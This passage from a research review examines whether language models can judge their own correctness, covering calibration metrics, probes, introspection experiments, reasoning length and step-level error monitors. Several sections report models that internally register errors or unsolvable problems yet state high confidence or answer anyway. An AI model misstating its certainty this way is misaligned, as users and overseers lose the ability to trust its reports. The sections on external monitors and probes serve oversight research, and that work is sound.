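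This result doesn't show that the models' ratings are unrelated to truth in general, because Zhao and colleagues selected the cases in which a correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases a correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. Zhao and colleagues didn't investigate those components in the same depth, so their study describes one source of overconfidence but leaves out at least one process that may counteract it.

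Steering the inflating components improved calibration, cutting Llama's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 on questions about more and less famous people and things. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to past success rates, did slightly better at 0.008 without changing the model's internals. The study reports no AUROC, but raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 worsened Llama's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161 even as its ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020. Since the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, the stronger steering probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

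### What probes and repeated samples recover

If ratings lean towards commitment, evidence of an error might still be elsewhere in the model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) trained probes on activations at the tokens containing the answer, and found these tokens especially informative about whether the answer was right. In some cases, a model repeatedly gave a wrong answer even though a probe could pick out the correct one among its samples. Stated confidence can also miss information about whether a mistake can be fixed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), it was barely better than chance at predicting whether a model would succeed in correcting a wrong answer.

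How much more information a probe recovers depends on the task. Gemma 4's correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as a combination of the model's token probabilities and both kinds of rating. In that experiment, the activations contained far more information than the outputs about what the model would do, but hardly any more about whether it was right.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared semantic entropy, their measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, with a probe, a classifier trained on the model's final activations. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the probe, even though only the probe learned from labelled examples. However, the probe needed only one pass through the model. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids most of the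 computation that sampling requires.

Probes often do badly on questions unlike those they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors trained on one dataset mostly failed to generalize to others, except where the tasks needed similar skills. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, and the predictions generalized partly to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. Probes trained on semantic entropy generalized better to new datasets than probes trained directly on correctness.

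One reason for these failures is that a probe can succeed without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that these words alone accounted for a substantial part of a probe's success on factual questions. A probe can learn that a model often gets questions about obscure people wrong. This is useful on a trivia quiz, but it won't help find a slip in an algebra problem.

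Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled training examples, but it has other difficulties in new domains. Matching answers by meaning is much harder for a 20-page report or a program than for a short fact. The threshold for concern may also need to change, since five different answers would be worrying for a date of birth but normal for a request to suggest a title.

Sampling misses falsehoods that a model has learned thoroughly, and probes may miss them too. According to Ashuach and colleagues, Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when a model makes a mistake by recalling wrong information, its internal states are indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. If so, neither a probe nor the model itself could detect the error from those states.

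### The dispute over introspection

Researchers attach a probe from outside the model. Whether the model itself can use the same information is a question about introspection. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: you know you are hungry without observing yourself, while others have to judge from your face or what you say.

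The best-known evidence that models have something similar comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added patterns associated with concepts such as bread to the activations of Claude models, then asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

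Later experiments found the effect in open models and traced part of its mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), written partly by Anthropic researchers, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength with no false alarms. Some of the model's internal features produce a default answer of "no", and an injection can activate other features that suppress them. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The version of Gemma without chatbot training showed no ability to detect injections, claiming to notice one about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

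As with confidence, a model's words can leave out information that its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that denied any injection, although its activations held a clear sign of one, which faded in the last layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that access is selective. It describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked what it is thinking about, while Claude is less able to report the rest of its processing.

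*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) disputes that such results show introspection in a strong sense. For that, a report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone (privileged access). It must also come from a representation of those states, and not just be caused by them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could detect injections very well, but few people would call that introspection.

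Lindsey's experiment meets the privileged access condition because the injection appears nowhere in the text. But a model could pass by noticing something odd, without recognizing that anyone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported injections in these trials too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

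The researchers also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so success on those tasks doesn't require a model to have any access to its own states.

These are strong objections to the broader claims, but they don't show that the models lack introspection. A person can notice a change in their mood and be wrong about its cause, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a real monitor could likewise misjudge the source of a change. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In support of introspection, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found that the model's reports followed the hidden changes. Shiller (2026), in *LLM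 Introspection*, reran a year of such experiments on many open models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concluded that other explanations account for much of the apparent introspection, and that it is now up to the companies to show that their models are different.

Even if Lindsey's side were clearly right, we would learn little about whether models can monitor their own reasoning. An injected pattern is a disturbance from outside, but a wrong answer usually comes from a model that is working normally, so a model could detect every injection and still miss all its own mistakes.

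### Can a model predict its own errors better than an outsider can?

In a more relevant test of privileged access, a model and an outsider of about equal ability would predict the model's errors. Both would see the same questions, answers and past results. If the model's predictions had a higher AUROC, the model would have information that the outsider lacked.

Comparison with an outsider has already undermined researchers' report that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave other models the same prompts and sentences. According to the summary in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They seem to have relied on the style of the text, which an outsider can also read.

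Models have done better at predicting their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But a model that can predict its answers may still be unable to tell which are wrong. For example, it might correctly predict that it will give Sydney as the capital of Australia without detecting the error.

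The evidence that models have privileged access to their own errors is weak. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama answered 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have done as well as either model. The study's other results are more persuasive, because when the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen, the stronger model, judged both models' answers better than Llama did.

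Ashuach and colleagues used probes to test whether a model's activations carry private information about whether it will answer correctly. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained one probe on the model's own activations and others on the activations of different models reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs of one model's success also helped predict another's.

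The researchers therefore retested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations had a small but fairly consistent advantage, typically 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. This advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal about whether the model had recalled a fact. This is the best evidence here that models have some private information about their own errors. But the advantage has little practical use, because the published figures imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, and nobody can know in advance which questions two models will disagree on.

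There was no such advantage in mathematics. Other models' activations predicted a model's success as well as its own did, and predicted it better on one set of school problems. Ashuach and colleagues infer that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies mostly in its structure, which any competent model can assess. But their probes used only activations from the question, before the model had written any steps, so a private signal could still arise while the model works on the problem.

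## Does longer reasoning make confidence more accurate or only higher?

Longer reasoning could make a model better at judging its answer, or it could just make the model more confident. It leaves room to test alternatives, and an answer that survives several real checks deserves more confidence. But the model also reads its own reasoning when it states its confidence. If it guesses early and then writes a page supporting the guess, it may treat that page as evidence that the guess is right.

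Longer reasoning can raise both a model's confidence and its accuracy, and the effect on calibration depends on which rises more. If extra reasoning raises an overconfident model's confidence by five percentage points and its accuracy by ten, the gap between them shrinks. If accuracy rises by only one point, the gap grows.

### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and placed their confidence in one of ten classes. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen was about as accurate as its chat counterpart (73% against 72%), but its ECE was lower (0.042 against 0.129). Its AUROC was only slightly higher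 (0.782 against 0.769).

The researchers report that the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full tables show only 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE on one set of mathematics questions. QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode also have identical figures in every column, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Counting the duplicated row once leaves 26 of 30, still a large majority.

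Most of these comparisons change a model's training as well as the length of its reasoning. To separate the two, Yoon and colleagues cut off each reasoning chain at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence rating. On factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration and discrimination mostly improved as the chain went on, while their accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary models showed no such trend, but they improved too when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796.

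They also edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and then asked it again for its answer and confidence. On TriviaQA, the edits had these effects:

| Reasoning the model could read | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Cutting the chain down to the text that supports the answer left ECE about as bad as with no reasoning. That fits both hypotheses, since testing alternatives seems to improve calibration and giving only one-sided support doesn't. The cut chains were also shorter, so length could explain part of the difference. But making the models think longer by adding "Wait" to the end of the chain did not reliably improve calibration.

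Removing the hedging phrases made the model more confident overall but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Doubt expressed in a chain may therefore be a poor sign of a mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 15,282 chains by 15 models. Training models to think made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often did not predict whether the answer was right.

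### Evidence that reasoning inflates confidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model was given 300 statements from the reports of the UN's climate panel and had to guess whether the panel's scientists had rated their confidence in each one as low, medium, high or very high. Its accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

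Its guesses also exceeded the scientists' ratings by 6% on average without thinking and by 21.3% with 384 tokens of thinking. On expert classifications of whether substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

The study is weaker evidence about self-monitoring than its title suggests, because nobody asked the model how sure it was of its own guess. A model can choose "very high" while doubting that the scientists chose that rating. The study shows that more thinking made Gemini overrate the strength of scientific evidence, which is a different fault from overrating its own certainty. With web search, the model's accuracy rose to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than thinking time. But the search may have found the reports themselves, which print each rating next to its statement.

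In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini for confidence in their own answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort, then averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% compared with low effort and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence also rose by about five points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more.

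The study also reports ECE on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. It rose with effort by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by selection, so ECE equals average confidence, and the rise means that both models became more confident in wrong answers. The study doesn't report how confidence changed on questions the models always got right, so we can't tell whether extra effort made wrong answers harder to spot.

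Longer reasoning should help less with recall, since a model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models without outside sources and found no consistent gain in factual accuracy from more computation. In some chains of reasoning, the model kept supporting a wrong first answer with invented details.

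Yet Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions. Their models answered most TriviaQA questions correctly, whereas SimpleQA is deliberately hard. They also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning. The first few hundred tokens may bring up the obvious alternatives and later ones mostly repeat them, but neither study tests this directly.

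### The lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn the idea of early commitment into a mathematical model. A language model first draws a guess from what it already believes. It then writes its reasoning token by token, with each token depending on the guess and on the text so far. Finally, it states a confidence that depends on how consistent the chain is with the guess. For a chain of t tokens, they define consistency as:

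C = (number of tokens that support the guess) / t

They assume that each new token is at least as likely to support the model's first guess as the one before it, because more and more of the preceding text supports it. Average consistency with the guess then never falls as the chain grows. If confidence increases with consistency, they argue, average confidence never falls either. Accuracy stays the same, because the final answer is right only if the first guess was. If that guess is right 60% of the time and confidence rises from 70% after a short chain to 95% after a long one, the overconfidence gap grows from 10 points to 35.

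The proof has a small gap, because higher average consistency guarantees higher average confidence only for some relationships between the two, such as a straight line. A bigger problem is that the lock-in model doesn't produce the pattern it is supposed to explain. Hiremath and Hiremath expect ECE to fall at first, as reasoning corrects surface errors, and to rise later. But reasoning never corrects anything in the lock-in model, so ECE could fall early only if the language model started out underconfident. The one they tested started out overconfident by 49 points.

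### Does the first guess stay fixed?

The lock-in model depends entirely on the assumption that the first guess never changes. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models revise their guesses. In their own results, a language model got 46% of answers right when it answered directly and 74% when the prompt told it to explore several approaches and check its work, an improvement that would have been impossible if the first guess were fixed.

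A weaker version of the premise, that the model commits to an answer partway through its reasoning, looks more plausible. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science problems, measuring after each step how strongly they favoured their eventual answer. In most chains, the model went from having no guess to its final answer within a single sentence. A significant part of the chain came after that sentence and had little effect on the answer.

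*First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of reflections after a model's first candidate answer left that answer unchanged. Depending on the test, this later text used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The low rate of change isn't necessarily a fault, because if the first candidate is usually right, most genuine checks will confirm it. Confirmation is a good reason for more confidence when the check is independent, but not when it only restates the earlier argument.

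Models can also recover from a mistake. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the small reasoning model usually did so when it could continue past an inserted false correction. The point at which a model commits to an answer seems to vary a lot from case to case. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines tasks where the answer is settled before the chain begins. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found that models relying on shortcuts tended to be highly confident early on, while confidence rose more gradually in chains that worked the answer out.

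Under the lock-in model, confidence should climb whether the guess is right or wrong. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared right and wrong chains on the same hard problems, and the right ones began with lower confidence and ended with relatively higher confidence. The effect was modest, but it suggests that a rise in confidence during reasoning can be some evidence that the answer is right.

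### An experiment with impossible figures

To test their prediction, Hiremath and Hiremath gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, such as how long a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. They varied the wording of the prompt to set four reasoning budgets and ran each three times. The last column below shows mean confidence, calculated as the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

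| Budget | Reported ECE | Overconfidence gap | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.954 |
| Light | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.732 | 0.981 |
| Medium | 0.050 | 0.336 | 0.653 | 0.989 |
| Heavy | 0.015 | 0.245 | 0.739 | 0.984 |

These figures can't all be right if they describe the same responses. ECE averages the size of the error in each confidence group, whereas overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out in the overall gap, so ECE can't be smaller than the gap. Without reasoning, ECE should be at least 0.493, but the table gives 0.044. Every row has this problem, including the one for Llama-3.3-70B, the only larger model, and averaging over three runs can't explain it.

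The error is more likely to be in the ECE column, because a model that is nearly always about 95% to 99% confident but right only 46% to 74% of the time must have a large ECE. The paper's claim that the gap exceeds 0.25 at every budget is also slightly wrong, since the table lists 0.249 for light reasoning and 0.245 for heavy reasoning.

Reported ECE falls steadily from light to heavy reasoning, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is smallest with heavy reasoning, so neither column shows the predicted rise. Confidence starts so close to 100% that it can hardly increase, so the gap depends mostly on accuracy. The gap is larger at the medium budget mainly because accuracy drops there, which could easily be chance with so few questions. Only 42% of responses across both models were usable. Responses that hedged instead of giving a number would have been excluded, which may have made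 confidence look higher than it was. The experiment gives no good reason to think longer reasoning worsens calibration.

### What seems to decide the direction

Reasoning can lower confidence when it turns up a solution the model had missed, because one missed solution is a good reason to suspect there are others. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks such as listing every valid timetable or every subset of some numbers with a given sum, and compared their stated confidence with the share of solutions they found. Models using short reasoning chains had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.78. Reasoning models did better, but the open ones still had an ECE above 0.56. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points, they found that more rounds of reflection led to more solutions and lower confidence.

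When a question can't be answered, more reasoning seems to make models less likely to say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models abstain, meaning they decline to give a definite answer, when, for example, a mathematics problem lacks a necessary number. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. When one of them, s1.1, was given up to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

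This is partly a failure of control, because the chains often contained doubt but the model answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally detect unsolvable problems but fail to decline them.

Reinforcement learning may contribute. It rewards a model for good outputs, which for reasoning tasks usually means reaching a checkable right answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 and found that abstention got worse after this stage, perhaps because the reward favours definite answers. But reasoning training doesn't worsen every form of self-assessment. R1-Distill-Qwen, which was better calibrated, and R1-Distill-Llama, one of the two models that abstained less, both learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The same kind of training may make confidence more accurate on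 answerable questions and also make models too ready to answer unanswerable ones, though the two studies used different base models and measures.

Results for numerical estimates conflict. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), the models' 95% confidence ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. *QuantSightBench* (2026) found that more effort generally improved calibration on forecasting questions, but barely improved it for GPT-5.1.

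The answer also depends on the type of confidence. In an experiment with models that process images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a model reason and answer repeatedly with its earlier attempts in view. After one round, its token-probability confidence was close to 100%. By contrast, *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) found that more computation could help models separate right answers from wrong ones by applying a threshold to the same kind of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before thinking and confidence stated afterwards measure different things, so the two are hard to compare.

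It remains unclear whether reasoning beyond a model's usual length makes its stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Yoon and colleagues found that AUROC, which measures this separation, improved as reasoning chains approached their natural end. Mei and colleagues varied reasoning effort directly but measured only accuracy and calibration. Settling the question would require testing one model on the same answerable and unanswerable questions at several reasoning budgets and reporting AUROC at each.

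## Can a model notice the step at which its reasoning goes wrong?

A model that makes a mistake partway through a chain of reasoning could notice it while writing the next steps or when rereading the finished chain. Repairing the mistake is a separate ability, since a model might correct a step once someone points to it but never find that step on its own. Researchers mostly test these abilities on mathematics and logic problems, where an error has a definite location.

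### Finding and repairing errors on rereading

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first mistake, if any, marked in each. The best model they tested, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of the chains. PaLM 2 did so in at most 25% of its own chains. The mistakes were fairly clear, since people with no special training agreed almost perfectly about where they were.

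The researchers then told PaLM 2 where each mistake was and had it rewrite the chain from that step. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%. Averaged over the five tasks, PaLM 2 fixed 28% of its wrong answers when told the location and 14% when rewriting from a random step, so about half of the benefit came from simply trying again.

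Current models are much better than earlier ones at finding errors in simple mathematics. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported in 2025 that models struggled to find the first error in a student's solution even when given the correct solution. When Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 the correct solutions in 2026, it found the exact step where the reasoning went wrong in 85 of 100 faulty chains and recognized 97 of 100 sound chains as correct. The two studies used different problems, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

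Proofs are harder to check. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct, but 0.74 when it also had to explain each step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many when checking proofs.

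In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, reread their own reasoning that had led to wrong answers and choose a point to restart from, with the aim of finding one that had no error before it. The models chose such a point in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model, when they had written the reasoning as separate steps with one idea in each. When the same reasoning was presented as continuous text, the range was 17% to 67%. A model could score well by always choosing the first step, but the larger models' choices clustered around the step that three Claude models had identified as the first error. Restarting before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it.

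The models were worse at detecting whether there was an error at all. They flagged 75.7% of their wrong answers but also 25.1% of their right ones. If a model with these rates were right 90% of the time, three quarters of the answers it flagged would be correct.

### The blind spot for a model's own errors

Does it matter who made the mistake? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" compares the two:

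blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower on its own text. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models often left errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message.

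Part of this gap may arise because a model has to start a new reply after a user's message but can stop after writing its own answer. In one example, a model whose reply already contained "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1 ended its turn there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of authorship from that of starting a new turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which suggests that these models could check their work but seldom started to.

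Tsui attributes the problem to the training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the reason why writing a token should make its error harder to detect as still unexplained.

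The blind spot seems to matter less for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Inserted errors are probably easier to recognise because they are often ones the model would never make, while it has already treated its natural mistakes as plausible.

### Ratings at the moment of the first error

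Theron's experiment tested whether models notice errors while they are still writing. Four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4) attempted each school or competition mathematics problem eight times, rating each step and the chain so far as they went. For each model, Theron kept only the problems it solved in some attempts and failed in others, so that every error was on a problem the model could solve. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each of the 2,017 faulty chains without seeing the ratings. In a blind check of 30 chains, Theron agreed with it on 28.

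| | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the chain at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average confidence in error-free chains | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors at which confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| AUROC of chain confidence, all steps together | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| AUROC of step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
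| AUROC of chain confidence, within the same step position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The ratings were almost useless for finding errors. Even Llama, the most responsive model, lowered its rating by 10 points or more at fewer than 1 in 11 errors, and did so at 4.1% of comparable sound steps.

The models failed to compound their doubt over successive steps, most clearly in Qwen's case. At the first error, Qwen's rating for the whole chain was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step ratings. The difference was under two points for the other models, but only because their step ratings were so close to 100% that the product hardly fell.

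Theron also looked for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model's confidence drops briefly after an error and then recovers unusually fast, hiding the problem. Theron found no sign that confidence recovered faster after errors than after dips in sound chains. But 88 of the 117 dips came from Llama, so this result is weak evidence about the other three models, whose confidence rarely dipped.

### Why the step number is the score to beat

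Step number did much better than the ratings because later steps are off track more often than earlier ones. Theron counted a chain as off track from its first error onwards, even if later steps followed correctly from the wrong result, so a chain could never get back on track. If each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error, 10% of chains are off track at step 1, 41% at step 5 and 65% at step 10. A monitor that only counted steps, and reported more doubt at each one, would get an AUROC of about 0.7.

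A monitor with that score may therefore have detected nothing. To remove the effect, Theron compared each step only with others at the same position, such as third steps with third steps. This gave the values of 0.500 to 0.561 in the table's last row.

The comparison also shows that the models' ratings contained little information. A model could have matched the step counter exactly by rating every step at 98% and multiplying the ratings together, without noticing any errors, and all four models did worse than that.

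A step's position can also help locate an error. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) recorded current models carrying out scientific workflows, and 116 runs contained an error. Always guessing the first tool call would have correctly located the first error in 68.1% of those runs. The experiment's setup may partly explain this figure, but any method for locating errors in those runs would need to beat it.

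### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

The models did respond to low ratings when Theron inserted them. Theron cut chains off just after the first error, replaced the model's ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The 10% rating raised the share of correct final answers by 3.7 (Mistral) to 22.5 (Phi-4) percentage points, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong.

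A plain sentence saying that the step contained an error worked better, raising the share of right answers to 35.2% for Llama and 43.0% for Phi-4. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the chain fell below 50% also helped. With that instruction, Qwen answered correctly in 38.0% of attempts after a 10% rating, compared with 27.5% without it. Most attempts still failed in every condition, so these models struggle with more than finding errors.

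The low rating also reduced accuracy when the step was correct. Llama then reached the right answer 81.8% of the time with a 95% rating but 68.8% with a 10% rating. With the added instruction, Llama went back to reconsider in 92.3% of continuations after an error and 91.7% after a correct step. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of continuations in both cases. Whether the models went back depended on the inserted rating and hardly at all on whether the step was wrong.

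### How often a monitor's alarms must be right

An external monitor could insert such doubt whenever it suspected an error. Whether this helps depends on its precision, meaning the share of its alarms that are right. Let p be the precision, G the gain in accuracy from a true alarm and L the loss from a false one. The average effect of an alarm is:

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L), the break-even precision.

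For Llama, true alarms raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points and false ones lowered it by 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. Out of 100 alarms at that precision, the 56 true ones would add about 5.7 right answers and the 44 false ones would remove about as many.

| | Gain after an error | Loss after a sound step | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6.3 points | 3.5 points | 35.8% |
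| Llama | 10.2 points | 13.0 points | 56.0% |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 7.6 points | 67.3% |
| Phi-4 | 22.5 points | 18.1 points | 44.6% |

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of alarms, because Theron measured the gain against an inserted 95% rating. A real monitor would replace the model's own rating. Llama recovered from 13.4% of errors with its own ratings and 10.6% with ratings set to 95%, so the gain over its own ratings is only 7.4 points. If the loss stays the same, the break-even precision rises to about 64%. The Phi-4 figures are also less certain, because they come from only 25 problems on which that model sometimes failed.

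A monitor's precision depends on both its quality and how common errors are. Suppose one step in ten contains a new error, and a monitor catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of sound steps. In 1,000 steps it raises 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, a precision of 47%. Based on the figures in the table, this monitor would help Qwen and Phi-4 but harm Llama and Mistral.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the chain. Theron gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If the first error comes at step six, there is only a 77% chance that the monitor reaches it without a false alarm. A monitor that works well on single steps can therefore do harm on long chains.

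### Step-by-step signals inside the model

The ratings might miss errors that show up in a model's token probabilities or activations. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, looked for such signals in three models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. One signal was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. A separate model, trained to judge individual steps, labelled each reasoning step right or wrong.

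On school word problems, entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.72, depending on the model. The AUROC was lowest on the hardest set, which included university-level problems, at 0.53 to 0.57. The models made the most mistakes on this set, so a monitor would have been most useful there.

These scores are mostly higher than those of the ratings in Theron's study, but they come from all steps pooled together, so position may explain part of the difference. The same problem affects a method that Ma and colleagues propose for improving the scores. It adds a discounted share of the scores of all later steps to each step's score, which raised AUROC in about two thirds of their comparisons. When the scores are positive, early steps get higher totals because more steps follow them. If later steps are wrong more often, that alone would raise AUROC. The method also needs the finished chain, so it can't flag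 an error while the model is writing.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for an internal signal of error. The researchers trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its chain of thought would reach a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. With activations from the first step alone, the probe reached 0.79, while a simple classifier reading the words of that step reached 0.59. The paper concludes that models detect their own errors internally but express confidence in them anyway.

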